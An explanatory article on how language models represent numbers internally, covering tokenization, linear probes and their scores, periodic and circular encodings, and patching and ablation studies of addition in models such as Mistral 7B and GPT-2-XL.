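# How language models encode numbers: digits, periodic features and helices

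## Tokens, probes and circles: what the studies rely on

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict how a text continues. It has no built-in calculator, yet even fairly small models add three-digit numbers almost without error. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, measured accuracies between 98.5 and 100 per cent for four open models on additions that involve no carrying. To add 347 to another number, a model has to represent 347 internally using only vectors, which are long lists of numbers.

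Researchers study how language models represent numbers as vectors. They first looked for a number's size along a single direction, and later found repeating patterns, circles and a helix. Their work addresses three questions that are easy to confuse: whether someone can read a number out of the model, what form the encoding takes, and whether the model uses that encoding to compute.

### How a number enters and leaves a model

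Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. How it cuts a number depends on the model. Meta's Llama 3 models have one token for each integer from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B has one for each digit (Levy and Geva, 2024, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*). So 347 is one token in Llama 3 and three tokens (3, 4 and 7) in Mistral 7B. Both designs are common. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen as using single-digit tokens, and the newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models as using multi-digit tokens.

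*IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a language model, found that Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left. It splits 12345 into 123 and 45, so the token 123 stands for 123 hundreds there but for 123 thousands in 123456. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) used commas to force grouping from the right and showed that the direction of grouping affects how well models do arithmetic. Many experiments on number encoding avoid the problem by using only numbers below 1,000.

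Tokenization also changes the task. For 347 + 231, Llama 3 has to produce all three digits of 578 in one step, while Gemma 2, a Google model that reads and writes single digits, produces the 5 before the 7 and the 8. The choice of tokens also affects how to interpret a digit-by-digit encoding. In a single-digit model, such an encoding may simply mirror the input. Llama 3's token for 347 does not represent the 3, 4 and 7 separately, so a digit-by-digit encoding there must come from what the model has learned. Baeumel and colleagues concentrate on models with multi-digit tokens for this reason.

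Each token has an embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. An attention layer moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network) transforms the information at one position. Both add their output to what is already there:

hidden state after a layer = previous hidden state + attention output + MLP output

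Mistral 7B splits a number like 347 into single-digit tokens, so attention has to move information about the 3 and the 4 to the position of the 7 before any single hidden state can represent the whole number. Levy and Geva therefore use the hidden state at the last digit and exclude the earliest layers from their averages.

At the end, an output matrix turns the last hidden state into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the model outputs the most likely token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "347 + 231 =", Llama 3 produces logits for 578, 577 and every other integer up to 999, so a researcher can plot the logits over the whole range.

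### Probes and their scores

A probe is a regression that predicts some target from a model's hidden state. To fit one, the researcher runs the model on many numbers, saves the hidden state h for each, and chooses weights w and an offset b that bring w·h + b as close as possible to the target. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used the base-2 logarithm of the number as the target and fitted the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. When the target is a category, such as the units digit, researchers can use logistic regression, which gives a probability for each class.

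Researchers have to test a probe on numbers they did not use to fit it. A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, so with only a thousand examples a linear map can usually fit any targets, even random ones. Researchers can also run a control task, where they fit the same kind of probe to random labels and check that it does much worse. Zhu and colleagues ran such a control with a random number of the same length as the real one.

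Studies score probes in several ways, which measure different things. The Pearson correlation measures how close the predictions and the true values come to falling on a straight line, with 1 as the maximum. R² is the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions account for. Either can be high even if no prediction is exactly right. If a probe reads the integers from 0 to 999 with a random error whose standard deviation is 20, the correlation is about 0.998, because an error of 20 is small compared with a range of a thousand. But rounding the probe's output to the nearest integer gives the correct number only about one time in fifty.

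A high correlation shows even less about precision when the probe predicts a number's logarithm. Zhu and colleagues used numbers of two to ten digits, which run from about 3 to 33 on the base-2 scale. An error of 0.1 is tiny on that scale, but it turns 347 into 372. They therefore also counted how often the probe's reading fell within 1 per cent of the true number. Despite high correlations, that share stayed below half in every layer. Seven whole numbers, from 344 to 350, lie within 1 per cent of 347, so even a reading that close may not identify the exact number.

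Accuracy is the natural score for categories, but guessing gets half the answers right for odd versus even and a tenth for the units digit. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 1 (or 100 per cent) for perfect classification. A probe that classifies the units digit correctly 55 per cent of the time has a κ of 0.5.

### 347 on a line, on three circles and in waves

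The simplest encoding places a number on a line, so 347 sits either at 347 or at its base-2 logarithm, 8.44. A digit circle spaces the ten digits evenly, like hours on a clock face. Digit t sits at an angle of t × 36°, so its coordinates are cos(2πt/10) and sin(2πt/10). A three-digit number takes three such circles, one for each digit. A wave encoding also uses pairs of cosine and sine, but it applies them to the whole number n with a chosen period T, as cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). Each pair repeats when n increases by T, so it depends only on n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T.

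| Encoding of 347 | Depends on | Angle | Cosine, sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds circle | 3 | 108° | −0.309, 0.951 |
| Tens circle | 4 | 144° | −0.809, 0.588 |
| Units circle | 7 | 252° | −0.309, −0.951 |
| Wave, period 2 | 347 mod 2 = 1 | 180° | −1, 0 |
| Wave, period 5 | 347 mod 5 = 2 | 144° | −0.809, 0.588 |
| Wave, period 10 | 347 mod 10 = 7 | 252° | −0.309, −0.951 |
| Wave, period 100 | 347 mod 100 = 47 | 169.2° | −0.982, 0.187 |
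| Wave, period 1000 | 347 | 124.9° | −0.572, 0.820 |

The units circle is the same as the wave of period 10, but the tens circle is different from the wave of period 100. On the tens circle, all the numbers from 340 to 349 share one point, and 350 is 36° further around. On the wave of period 100, adding 1 always moves the point by 3.6°, whether or not the tens digit changes.

The encodings also differ in how much noise they tolerate. On the wave of period 1000, 347 and 348 are only 0.36° apart, so a small error can confuse them. On the wave of period 10 they are 36° apart, but 347, 357 and 947 all share the same position. An encoding made of waves therefore needs long periods for the rough size and short ones for the last digit. *FoNE* (2025), a proposal for hand-built number embeddings, combines periods in this way. Its embedding of 18 begins with one cosine-sine pair for 18 mod 10 and another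 for 18 mod 100, and it recovers each digit by finding the closest match.

Features with periods 2 and 5 can together identify the units digit. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found this arrangement in a model that had learned to multiply, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on a second, parallel one. An encoding can also combine a line with circles of several periods, forming a generalized helix.

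### What "linear" can mean

Researchers use the word "linear" for three different claims about how a model encodes a quantity. The first is that a linear map can read the quantity from the hidden state h, so that w·h + b approximates it for some w and b. The second, which is stronger, is that the quantity lies along one direction, so that the hidden state moves along a single line as the number increases. The third is that position on this line is proportional to the value, not to its logarithm.

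A linear probe can recover a number's value, fully or in part, from a model that has no magnitude direction. If a model stored the hundreds, tens and units digits along three separate directions, the numbers would form a ten by ten by ten grid rather than a line, but the linear map 100 × hundreds + 10 × tens + units would still read the value perfectly. Digit circles show the same effect in a weaker form. If a hidden state held only the three circles in the table, the best linear probe for the value would account for 63 per cent of its variation, a correlation of about 0.80.

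The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper says models encode value "linearly", but the paper's probe predicts the logarithm of that value. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale represent equal ratios, so in base 2 the step from 3 to 4 is 0.415, and the step from 347 to 348 is a hundred times smaller.

Levy and Geva call digit circles a non-linear representation, but the probe they use to find a circle is a matrix with two rows, one for the cosine and one for the sine, and both coordinates are as linearly readable as any magnitude. The only non-linear step comes afterwards, when an arctangent turns the two coordinates into an angle and hence a digit. That step is unnecessary, because the ten points are the corners of a regular polygon. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other nine, so an ordinary linear classifier can identify the digit. The real dispute is over whether the model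 encodes the number's size, its digits or its residues.

### The Fourier transform over the integers

Write down, for every integer from 0 to 999, a 1 if it ends in 7 and a 0 if it does not. This list repeats every ten steps, and a handful of waves reproduces it exactly. With m = n − 7, the entry for n is

1/10 × [1 + 2 cos(2πm/10) + 2 cos(2πm/5) + 2 cos(2π·3m/10) + 2 cos(2π·2m/5) + cos(πm)]

The periods are 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. At 347 every cosine equals 1 and the bracket adds up to 10, but at numbers that end in any other digit the terms cancel to zero. It therefore takes several waves to represent whether a number ends in a particular digit, which is why studies of decimal numbers find periods such as 5 and 2.5 alongside 10.

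The Fourier transform finds such waves in any list. It measures the component with period T by multiplying the list, entry by entry, by a cosine and a sine of that period and adding up the products. If the list repeats with period T, the products add up to a large total, and otherwise they mostly cancel. For a list of 1,000 entries the available periods are 1000/k for whole numbers k, so k = 100 gives period 10 and k = 500 gives period 2.

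Each coordinate of a model's embedding gives a list of values for the tokens 0 to 999. Fu and colleagues add the squared strengths of the waves at each period over all coordinates and look for spikes, which are periods that stand out from their neighbours. Every list of numbers is a sum of waves, so the informative result is that a few periods carry far more than the rest. A straight line from 0 to 999 has about 61 per cent of its variation in the wave of period 1000, so a strong long-period component is as consistent with a magnitude direction as with a large circle. Fu and colleagues also prove that a spike at period 10 does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the units digit.

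### Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asked whether a model uses the information a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may not, because a hidden state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also notes that probes can succeed on vectors with no causal link to the output. For example, Zhu and colleagues could read the first number of an addition at every later token position, but replacing the hidden states at the ordinary words in between hardly changed the answer.

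That replacement is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model on a source prompt and save its internal values, then run it on a second prompt, overwrite a chosen part with the saved values, and see how the output changes. In an example from Baeumel and colleagues, the source prompt is 261 + 512 (= 773) and the second is 347 + 231 (= 578). They copied across only the values of the MLP neurons they had linked to the units digit, and the model answered 573, with the units digit from the source and the other two digits unchanged.

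Patching a whole hidden state shows that the position matters, but not how the number is encoded there. To test whether the model uses a particular encoding, the experimenter has to change that component alone. For 347, reversing the signs of both coordinates on the tens-digit circle gives (0.809, −0.588), the point for 9. If the model uses the circle, it should now treat the number as 397. Levy and Geva ran interventions of this kind.

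Ablation removes part of a model's activations instead of swapping it. The experimenter can overwrite a component's output with zeros or its average, or subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along a probe's direction. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues filtered out all waves above or below a chosen frequency and examined the resulting errors.

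Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching in most cases, partly because zeroing a component can push a model into states it never normally enters, where it may fail for reasons unrelated to that component. Ablation can also hide a component's role, because some models have backup components that become active when the usual one is removed. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use the removed component. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so a swap between two sums that share a units digit cannot reveal where the model stores that digit.

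## What a linear probe for a number's value recovers and misses

Researchers looking for numbers inside language models first looked for a number's size. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) fitted linear probes to the word embeddings of the time. The probes recovered integers up to 999 with a typical error of 23 from GloVe embeddings and 64 from BERT, but failed on numbers outside their training range.

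*Language Models Know the Value of Numbers* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) shifted the search for a number's value to the hidden states of large language models. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. Much of the later work on number encoding builds on the paper or disputes it.

### The experiment and its scores

Zhu and colleagues wrote 9,000 addition questions, each adding two numbers of the same length, with 1,000 questions for each length from two to ten digits. They ran the questions through Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B and saved the hidden states after every layer. They fitted separate probes to predict the first number and the second number, each from the hidden state at its last digit, and the model's own answer from the hidden state at the last token of the question. They used 80 per cent of the questions for fitting and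 the rest for validation and testing.

The probes were trained to predict each number's logarithm because ordinary regression becomes unstable when the targets range from tens to billions. This choice is therefore not evidence that the models themselves represent numbers on a logarithmic scale.

The correlation and R² were very high in every layer, including the first, and dipped slightly in the late ones. However, fewer than half of the probe's estimates in any layer came within 1 per cent of the true number. Mistral 7B scored better than both Llama models on every measure, and the 13B Llama model did no better than the 7B one. Subtraction questions gave similar results.

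A probe's estimates can be useful even when they are imprecise. The models' accuracy at addition fell sharply at six digits, and some of their wrong answers were far off. When Zhu and colleagues added the probe's estimates of the two numbers, the total was rarely exact but stayed close to the true sum.

### How much of the score comes from counting digits

The high R² is weak evidence that the models encode value, because the range of numbers almost guarantees it. If a hidden state encoded only how many digits a number has, the best probe would predict one value for each length, such as about 475 for every three-digit number, including 347, and about 4,750 for every four-digit number.

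The R² of such a probe is easy to work out. Each extra digit adds log₂ 10, or about 3.32, to the target. With nine equally common lengths, the variance between lengths is

(9² − 1)/12 × 3.32² ≈ 73.6

Zhu and colleagues sampled numbers at random within each length. If those numbers are uniform, the variance within a length is only about 0.72. The digit-counting probe captures all the variance between lengths and none of the variance within them, so

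R² = 73.6 / (73.6 + 0.72) ≈ 0.99

An R² of 0.99 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.995, yet this probe would land within 1 per cent of the true number only about one time in a hundred. If the errors follow a bell curve, even a probe with an R² of 0.99999 on this dataset would miss that margin more than half the time.

The same calculation applies to the control task, which used random numbers of the same length. A probe could also reach an R² of 0.99 when predicting those numbers, although they never appeared in the questions. Zhu and colleagues compared squared errors in this test and found them consistently smaller for the real numbers. The hidden states therefore carry more information about size than the digit count alone.

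That extra information seems to build up over the layers. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, a plot of the probe's predictions against the true values showed horizontal stripes for numbers of the same length, much like the plot for a probe that only counts digits. By layer 10 the predictions were close to the true values, and by layer 30 they were noisy again. The researchers conjectured that the model starts with a rough estimate based on the number of tokens and then refines it. Llama 2 reads one digit per token, so a number's length is available almost immediately. The high correlation in the first layer therefore doesn't show that the model has already computed the value.

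In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) fitted the same kind of probe to seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using numbers in ordinary form and in scientific notation. On short synthetic questions, the probe at the best layer of Mistral 7B had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3 per cent. On numbers in real scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19 per cent.

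The probes also transferred poorly between formats. A probe fitted only to ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted only to scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary decimals. A probe fitted to both formats did well on both, so the formats may share a direction, but a probe can fit one format well without finding it.

Yuchi and colleagues then used the probe's readings to decide which of two numbers was larger. Accuracy began to fall once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other and dropped to chance when they were within about 15 per cent. The models themselves compared numbers written in the same notation without error, so they must have finer information than the probe recovers.

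### Why a more flexible probe did no better

Zhu and colleagues thought the low accuracy could mean that the encoding was non-linear or just imprecise. To test for non-linearity, they trained an MLP probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, on the same hidden states. It did no better than the linear probe, so they concluded that models encode values linearly or nearly so.

This comparison does not rule out a periodic code. A hidden state could contain a perfect circle for the units digit and neither probe would reveal it, because both were trained only to minimise the squared error of a predicted logarithm, which the last digits barely affect. For a three-digit number, adding the units digit to a prediction based on the hundreds and tens digits lowers the mean squared error by about 0.00017, in a dataset whose total variance is about 74. For a ten-digit number, the gain is practically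 zero.

The leading digits matter more for this target. A network that recovered a number's length and first three digits could estimate every number to within 1 per cent, which the MLP probe did not do. But the probe had more than a million weights and only about 7,200 training examples, so its failure is weak evidence that the digits were missing. Levy and Geva later found digits at the same position in Mistral 7B, using probes trained to predict the digits.

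*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) shows how much the form of the target matters. The researchers trained probes on Gemma 2 2B's hidden states at the equals sign of three-digit additions to predict the first digit of the answer the model was about to give. One probe, a linear regression with the same ridge penalty that Zhu and colleagues had used, produced a single number, which they rounded to the nearest digit. It did poorly in every layer. A logistic regression, which is also linear but gives each digit its own score, reached about 92 per cent accuracy in the last few layers. An MLP probe with a score for each digit and a probe for a digit circle did about as well.

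A digit circle would explain this pattern. The best linear regression from the circle's two coordinates back to the digit gives these readings:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear reading | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

Eight of the ten readings are wrong after rounding, and those for 4 and 5 fall exactly halfway between two digits. The digits' positions on the circle are exact, so the logistic regression can still succeed.

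A probe can fit a number's value well without revealing much about what else the vector contains. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, yet the principal components, the main directions of variation, explained less than 40 per cent of the variance in those embeddings. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) read numbers much more accurately with a probe built from sine waves, and they attribute the low accuracy of earlier readings to the probes rather than the models.

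### Patching 5678 one digit at a time

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model uses the value that a probe can read. They gave Mistral 7B four-digit additions, most of which it answers correctly. In one example, they patched hidden states from 9999 + 1234 into the run on 5678 + 1234 at layer 8, one digit position at a time.

| Position overwritten | Model's answer | Sum that gives this answer |
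|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| The 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| The 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| The 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| The 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |
| All four | 11233 | 9999 + 1234 |

The result for the 8 is the most informative because the model has processed the whole number by the last digit, and a probe can recover the value 9999 from the hidden state copied there. If the model took the number's value from that position, the answer should have been 11233, but it rose by only 1, as though only the units digit had changed. The model therefore used only one digit of the value that the probe could recover.

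Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model builds the number from scratch at each position rather than reusing the value it has already encoded. The result is hard to reconcile with a model that adds two magnitudes.

This may not carry over to other models. Mistral 7B splits numbers into single-digit tokens, so it can keep each digit at its own position until that digit is used. Llama 3 represents 347 as one token, so swapping the hidden state at that token would replace all three digits at once.

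### Pushing the answer up

Patching the number tokens had a large effect only before layer 14. After layer 20, what mattered was the last token of the question, where the probe could read the model's coming answer. Zhu and colleagues tested the magnitude direction itself at this position. With w as the probe's weights, they changed the hidden state h to

h + 2 × w/|w|

This moves the hidden state two units in the direction that raises the probe's reading, at each of six consecutive layers and for every new token the model produces.

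The edit counted as a success if the answer became larger. It worked best in layers 14 to 19, where it succeeded on 73 per cent of 1,000 questions. Pushing the other way made answers smaller, with a similar pattern across the layers. A control edit that lengthened the hidden state along its own direction succeeded far less often. The direction used in the main edit therefore has some influence on the size of the answer.

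The criterion is very lenient. For 2936 + 3519, the model normally gives the correct answer, 6455, but after the push it gave 12515. That counts as a success because the answer increased, although the experimenters had not predicted a specific number. Replacing each answer with a random one from the same range would also raise about half of them. Mistral 7B also writes its answers from left to right, one digit at a time, so a larger first digit or one extra digit is enough to make the answer larger. The test therefore cannot show whether the push changed the value as a whole or only the leading digits.

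In a more demanding test, Zhu and colleagues calculated the shift that should move the probe's reading to a chosen value, but the model still gave its original answer. They suspected that a straight shift moves the hidden state outside the region the model normally uses, and that the edit may have to rotate the state instead. Levy and Geva used a linear edit to target specific numbers, and it produced the exact number in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

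A coarse sense of magnitude is better suited to comparison questions, since the model only has to decide which number is larger. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2025) tested three language models on questions such as which of two footballers was born first. It found small linear subspaces, each a handful of directions in the hidden state, that encoded attributes such as when a person was born. Changing the hidden states within these subspaces altered the models' answers.

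A model can also fail to use a comparison that a probe can read. Yuchi and colleagues asked their seven models to compare a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary form. A linear classifier identified the larger number from the hidden state in 93 to 99 per cent of cases, but the models answered correctly in only 50 to 70 per cent. So models encode a number's rough size in a form that a linear probe can read, and changing that encoding can affect an answer. But none of these experiments shows a model using it to work out the exact digits of a sum.

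## Periodic components in GPT-2-XL when it adds

To get 108 from 15 + 93, a model needs more than the rough size of the answer, because 107 and 109 are almost the same size as 108. In June 2024, Zhou and colleagues published the first detailed evidence that, when it adds, a language model trained on general text also uses periodic components, which are patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers.

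The researchers worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Its tokenizer has a single token for every number up to 520, so they added pairs of numbers from 0 to 260 to keep every sum to one token. They wrote each pair as a question in one of five wordings, such as "Put together 15 and 93". They then fine-tuned the model on 27,400 of these questions, which means they continued its training on this narrower task. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74 per cent of the 3,420 test questions correctly. The most detailed results therefore describe a version of GPT-2-XL specialised in addition, not the model OpenAI released.

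### How each layer changes the scores

Zhou and colleagues first used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state after each layer to see which number the model would give if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, that number was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct answer, and later layers corrected the remaining error. The researchers argue that if the model had recalled a memorised sum, the answer should have appeared at particular layers, without this gradual approach.

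The logit lens doesn't always accurately show what a hidden state contains. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens consistently gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. The model may therefore have already computed the answer by layer 25, even if the logit lens shows a wrong one there.

The more revealing step was to apply the output matrix to what each layer adds to the hidden state:

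logits from one layer = output matrix × that layer's attention or MLP output

The final logits are the sum of these contributions and the starting embedding's contribution, apart from a normalisation step that the paper's equations omit. Each contribution is a list of scores, one for every candidate answer from 0 to 520.

Zhou and colleagues plotted these scores for 15 + 93 and saw stripes. The MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the MLP in layer 45 produced a pattern that repeated every ten numbers. The attention output in layer 40 gave higher scores to numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. Most MLP layers also gave higher scores to numbers close to 108.

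The researchers named these two effects approximation and classification. Approximation raises the scores of all numbers near the answer, such as 107, 108 and 109. Classification raises the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by the pattern's period, so a pattern of period 10 raises the scores of 8, 108 and 508 equally.

Zhou and colleagues measured the stripes by taking a Fourier transform of each list of scores. With candidates from 0 to 520, the available periods are 520/k for whole numbers k from 1 to 260. They counted components with k of 50 or more, and so periods of 10.4 or shorter, as high-frequency. Averaged over all test questions, the attention and MLP outputs of the last 15 layers both had strong components with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLP outputs also had strong long-period components, which were much weaker in the attention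 outputs.

The same periods appeared when the researchers wrote the questions as "15,93+". They also appeared, along with a period of about 3.3, in a copy of the model fine-tuned to multiply, although that copy reached only 74.6 per cent accuracy.

The peaks alone are weaker evidence than they may seem, because GPT-2's standard design uses the embedding table as the output matrix, and the number embeddings have strong components with these periods. Multiplying this table by almost any vector would give scores with similar peaks in their spectrum. But an arbitrary vector would not line the waves up with the correct answer. For 15 + 93 = 108, the favoured numbers were the even ones and those ending in 8, a pattern that depends on the question.

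### Five waves that add up to 108

Zhou and colleagues added together the five strongest waves in the final logits for 15 + 93. The total was highest at 108, the correct answer, so five of the 260 waves were enough to identify it.

For a simplified calculation, suppose the five waves have periods of 520, 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, equal strength, and a peak at exactly 108. In the real model, their strengths differ and the long waves do not peak exactly at 108.

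| Candidate | Period 520 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2.5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| 109 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −1.000 | 0.309 |
| 110 | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 1.809 |
| 113 | 0.998 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.998 |
| 118 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.993 |
| 208 | 0.355 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.355 |

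The short waves easily separate 108 from its neighbours, but one short wave is not always enough. The waves of period 5 and 2.5 each have the same value at 108 and 113, so separating those two numbers takes a wave of period 10 or 2.

None of the short waves can separate 108 from 118 or 208, because all four repeat every ten numbers. In this example, only the wave of period 520 is higher at 108 than at 118, by just 0.007. A small error in the long wave would make the model answer 118 or 98. A model needs stronger long waves, or several with different periods, to make such mistakes less likely.

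### Why a long wave cannot settle the exact answer

The balance between a wave's cosine and sine determines the angle at which the wave peaks. For a wave of period 520, an error of more than 0.35° in that angle moves the peak closer to a different number. For a wave of period 10, the error must exceed 18° to do this.

The long wave is also very flat near its peak. Even if it peaks exactly at 108, its value at 109 is only 0.007 per cent lower, so small disturbances elsewhere in the scores can easily outweigh the difference. A wave of period 2, by contrast, goes from its highest to its lowest value in a single step.

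Zhou and colleagues describe finding the exact position on the wave of period 520 as a classification task with 520 classes, compared with two for telling odd from even. They tested this difference by removing all but one wave from the attention and MLP outputs. With only the wave of period 2, the model's answer was correctly odd or even 99.59 per cent of the time. With only the wave of period 520, the answer was wrong about 96.5 per cent of the time, but the wrong answers formed a bell curve around the correct sum.

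The long wave therefore only has to be accurate enough to favour the right group of ten, and the short waves can identify the number within that group. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests a similar reason why Llama 3.1 8B has several circles, but leaves the question open.

### Removing the long or the short waves

To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered the outputs of its layers. They replaced each output with the closest vector whose logits contained none of the unwanted frequencies. Without filtering, the model's accuracy was 99.74 per cent. The table gives its accuracy after each kind of filtering.

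| Outputs filtered | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| MLP only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |

Without long waves in the MLP outputs, every error the model made was a multiple of ten, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still correct. Without short waves in the attention outputs, every error was smaller than 6, so the model's answers were still close to the correct sum but often had the wrong last digit.

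This pattern is the best evidence in the paper that the model uses the waves. The filters, like any ablation, could do damage just by creating unusual hidden states, and Zhou and colleagues did not report a control that removed an equal number of arbitrary directions. But general damage would be unlikely to spare the last digit in one case and the approximate size in the other. The number of waves removed doesn't explain the results either. By the paper's threshold, only 49 of the 260 waves are long, but removing them did more harm than removing the other 211.

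Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly approximate and the attention layers mainly classify. The table supports this difference in emphasis, but the division is far from strict. Removing short waves from the attention outputs lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and removing them from the MLP outputs lowered it by less than 2. Removing them from both lowered it by about 73 points, much more than the two separate drops combined. The MLP layers therefore carry short waves that can partly make up for missing ones in the attention outputs.

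Long waves show a similar effect. Filtering them out of the attention outputs alone made almost no difference, but doing so after they had been removed from the MLP outputs reduced accuracy from 35.9 to 5.9 per cent. The first version of the paper attributed approximation mainly to the MLP layers. The version that Zhou and colleagues presented at NeurIPS later that year added that attention also contributes. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, attribute the computation of the sum in another model, GPT-J, mainly to MLP layers.

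The filters test how the waves affect the scores of possible answers, but they do not show how the model combines 15 and 93 to make those waves peak at the right place. Researchers had already found similar waves in small networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Ordinary addition has no wraparound, so a model could in principle do it without periodic components.

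### What pre-training contributes

The periodic components are present before GPT-2-XL learns the addition task. Zhou and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 520 and found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They saw similar peaks in the embeddings of RoBERTa and Phi-2. When they grouped GPT-2's number embeddings by similarity, the groups reflected both size and whether a number was a multiple of ten.

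Such peaks do not guarantee that a probe can recover the remainders, so Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on GPT-2-XL's embeddings. The probes identified the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly, with κ values between 98.4 and 99.8 per cent.

To find out whether pre-training matters for addition, Zhou and colleagues trained a second GPT-2-XL from random weights on the addition questions alone. Even after 500 passes through the training questions, compared with 50 for the fine-tuned model, it reached 94.44 per cent accuracy. It had no prominent short waves in its embeddings or layer outputs, and a single MLP, in layer 40, determined its answers. All its answers were within 2 of the correct sum.

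This model shows that fairly accurate addition does not require periodic components. With sums up to 520, an approximation can be precise enough to give the exact answer about 19 times out of 20. The model's errors also fit with approximation alone, which can produce answers that are off by 1 but has no particular tendency to produce answers that are off by exactly 10.

The effect of pre-training was larger in GPT-2-small, a model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. It reached 53.95 per cent accuracy when trained from scratch on the addition questions. In another setup, the researchers gave it the embeddings from pre-training, kept them fixed, and trained all the other weights from random starting values. With these embeddings, it reached 100 per cent in each of five runs and learned much faster. It also outperformed the GPT-2-XL trained from scratch, which has about twelve times as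 many parameters.

In the conference version, Zhou and colleagues added that periodic components appeared in the outputs of most of GPT-2-small's layers when it had the pre-trained embeddings, but not when it lacked them. The embeddings clearly helped the model add, but they contain information about size as well as remainders, so the experiment doesn't show that the periodic components alone caused the improvement. Removing only those components from the fixed embeddings would test that more directly. Some periodicity in the layer outputs would also be expected if the model used the same fixed embedding table to score its answers.

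Models can also learn these components without pre-training on text. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters from scratch on addition. When numbers could have up to nine digits and took up several tokens, the models developed clear peaks at the expected periods, and linear probes could read the remainders almost perfectly. When every number and sum fit in one token, as in the GPT-2-XL experiments, the results varied with the training method and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance.

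Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to how numbers are split into tokens. If each token holds three digits, the last token of a longer sum has to wrap around from 999 to 0, so the model must learn modular addition. A sum that fits into one token never requires this. The GPT-2-XL trained from scratch may lack periodic components because it was trained on such small sums.

### Evidence from other models

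Zhou and colleagues also examined two larger open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), without fine-tuning them. They put four solved examples in each prompt because the models could not do the task without them. The attention and MLP outputs in the last 15 layers again had strong components with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, so these components also appear without fine-tuning on these questions.

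The evidence for what these models do with the components is weaker, because the researchers ran their filter experiments only on the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. For GPT-J and Phi-2, the evidence that the components affect the answers comes from the models' errors. 93 per cent of GPT-J's errors and 73 per cent of Phi-2's were multiples of ten, compared with about 10 per cent expected if error sizes were random. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe these findings on larger models as preliminary.

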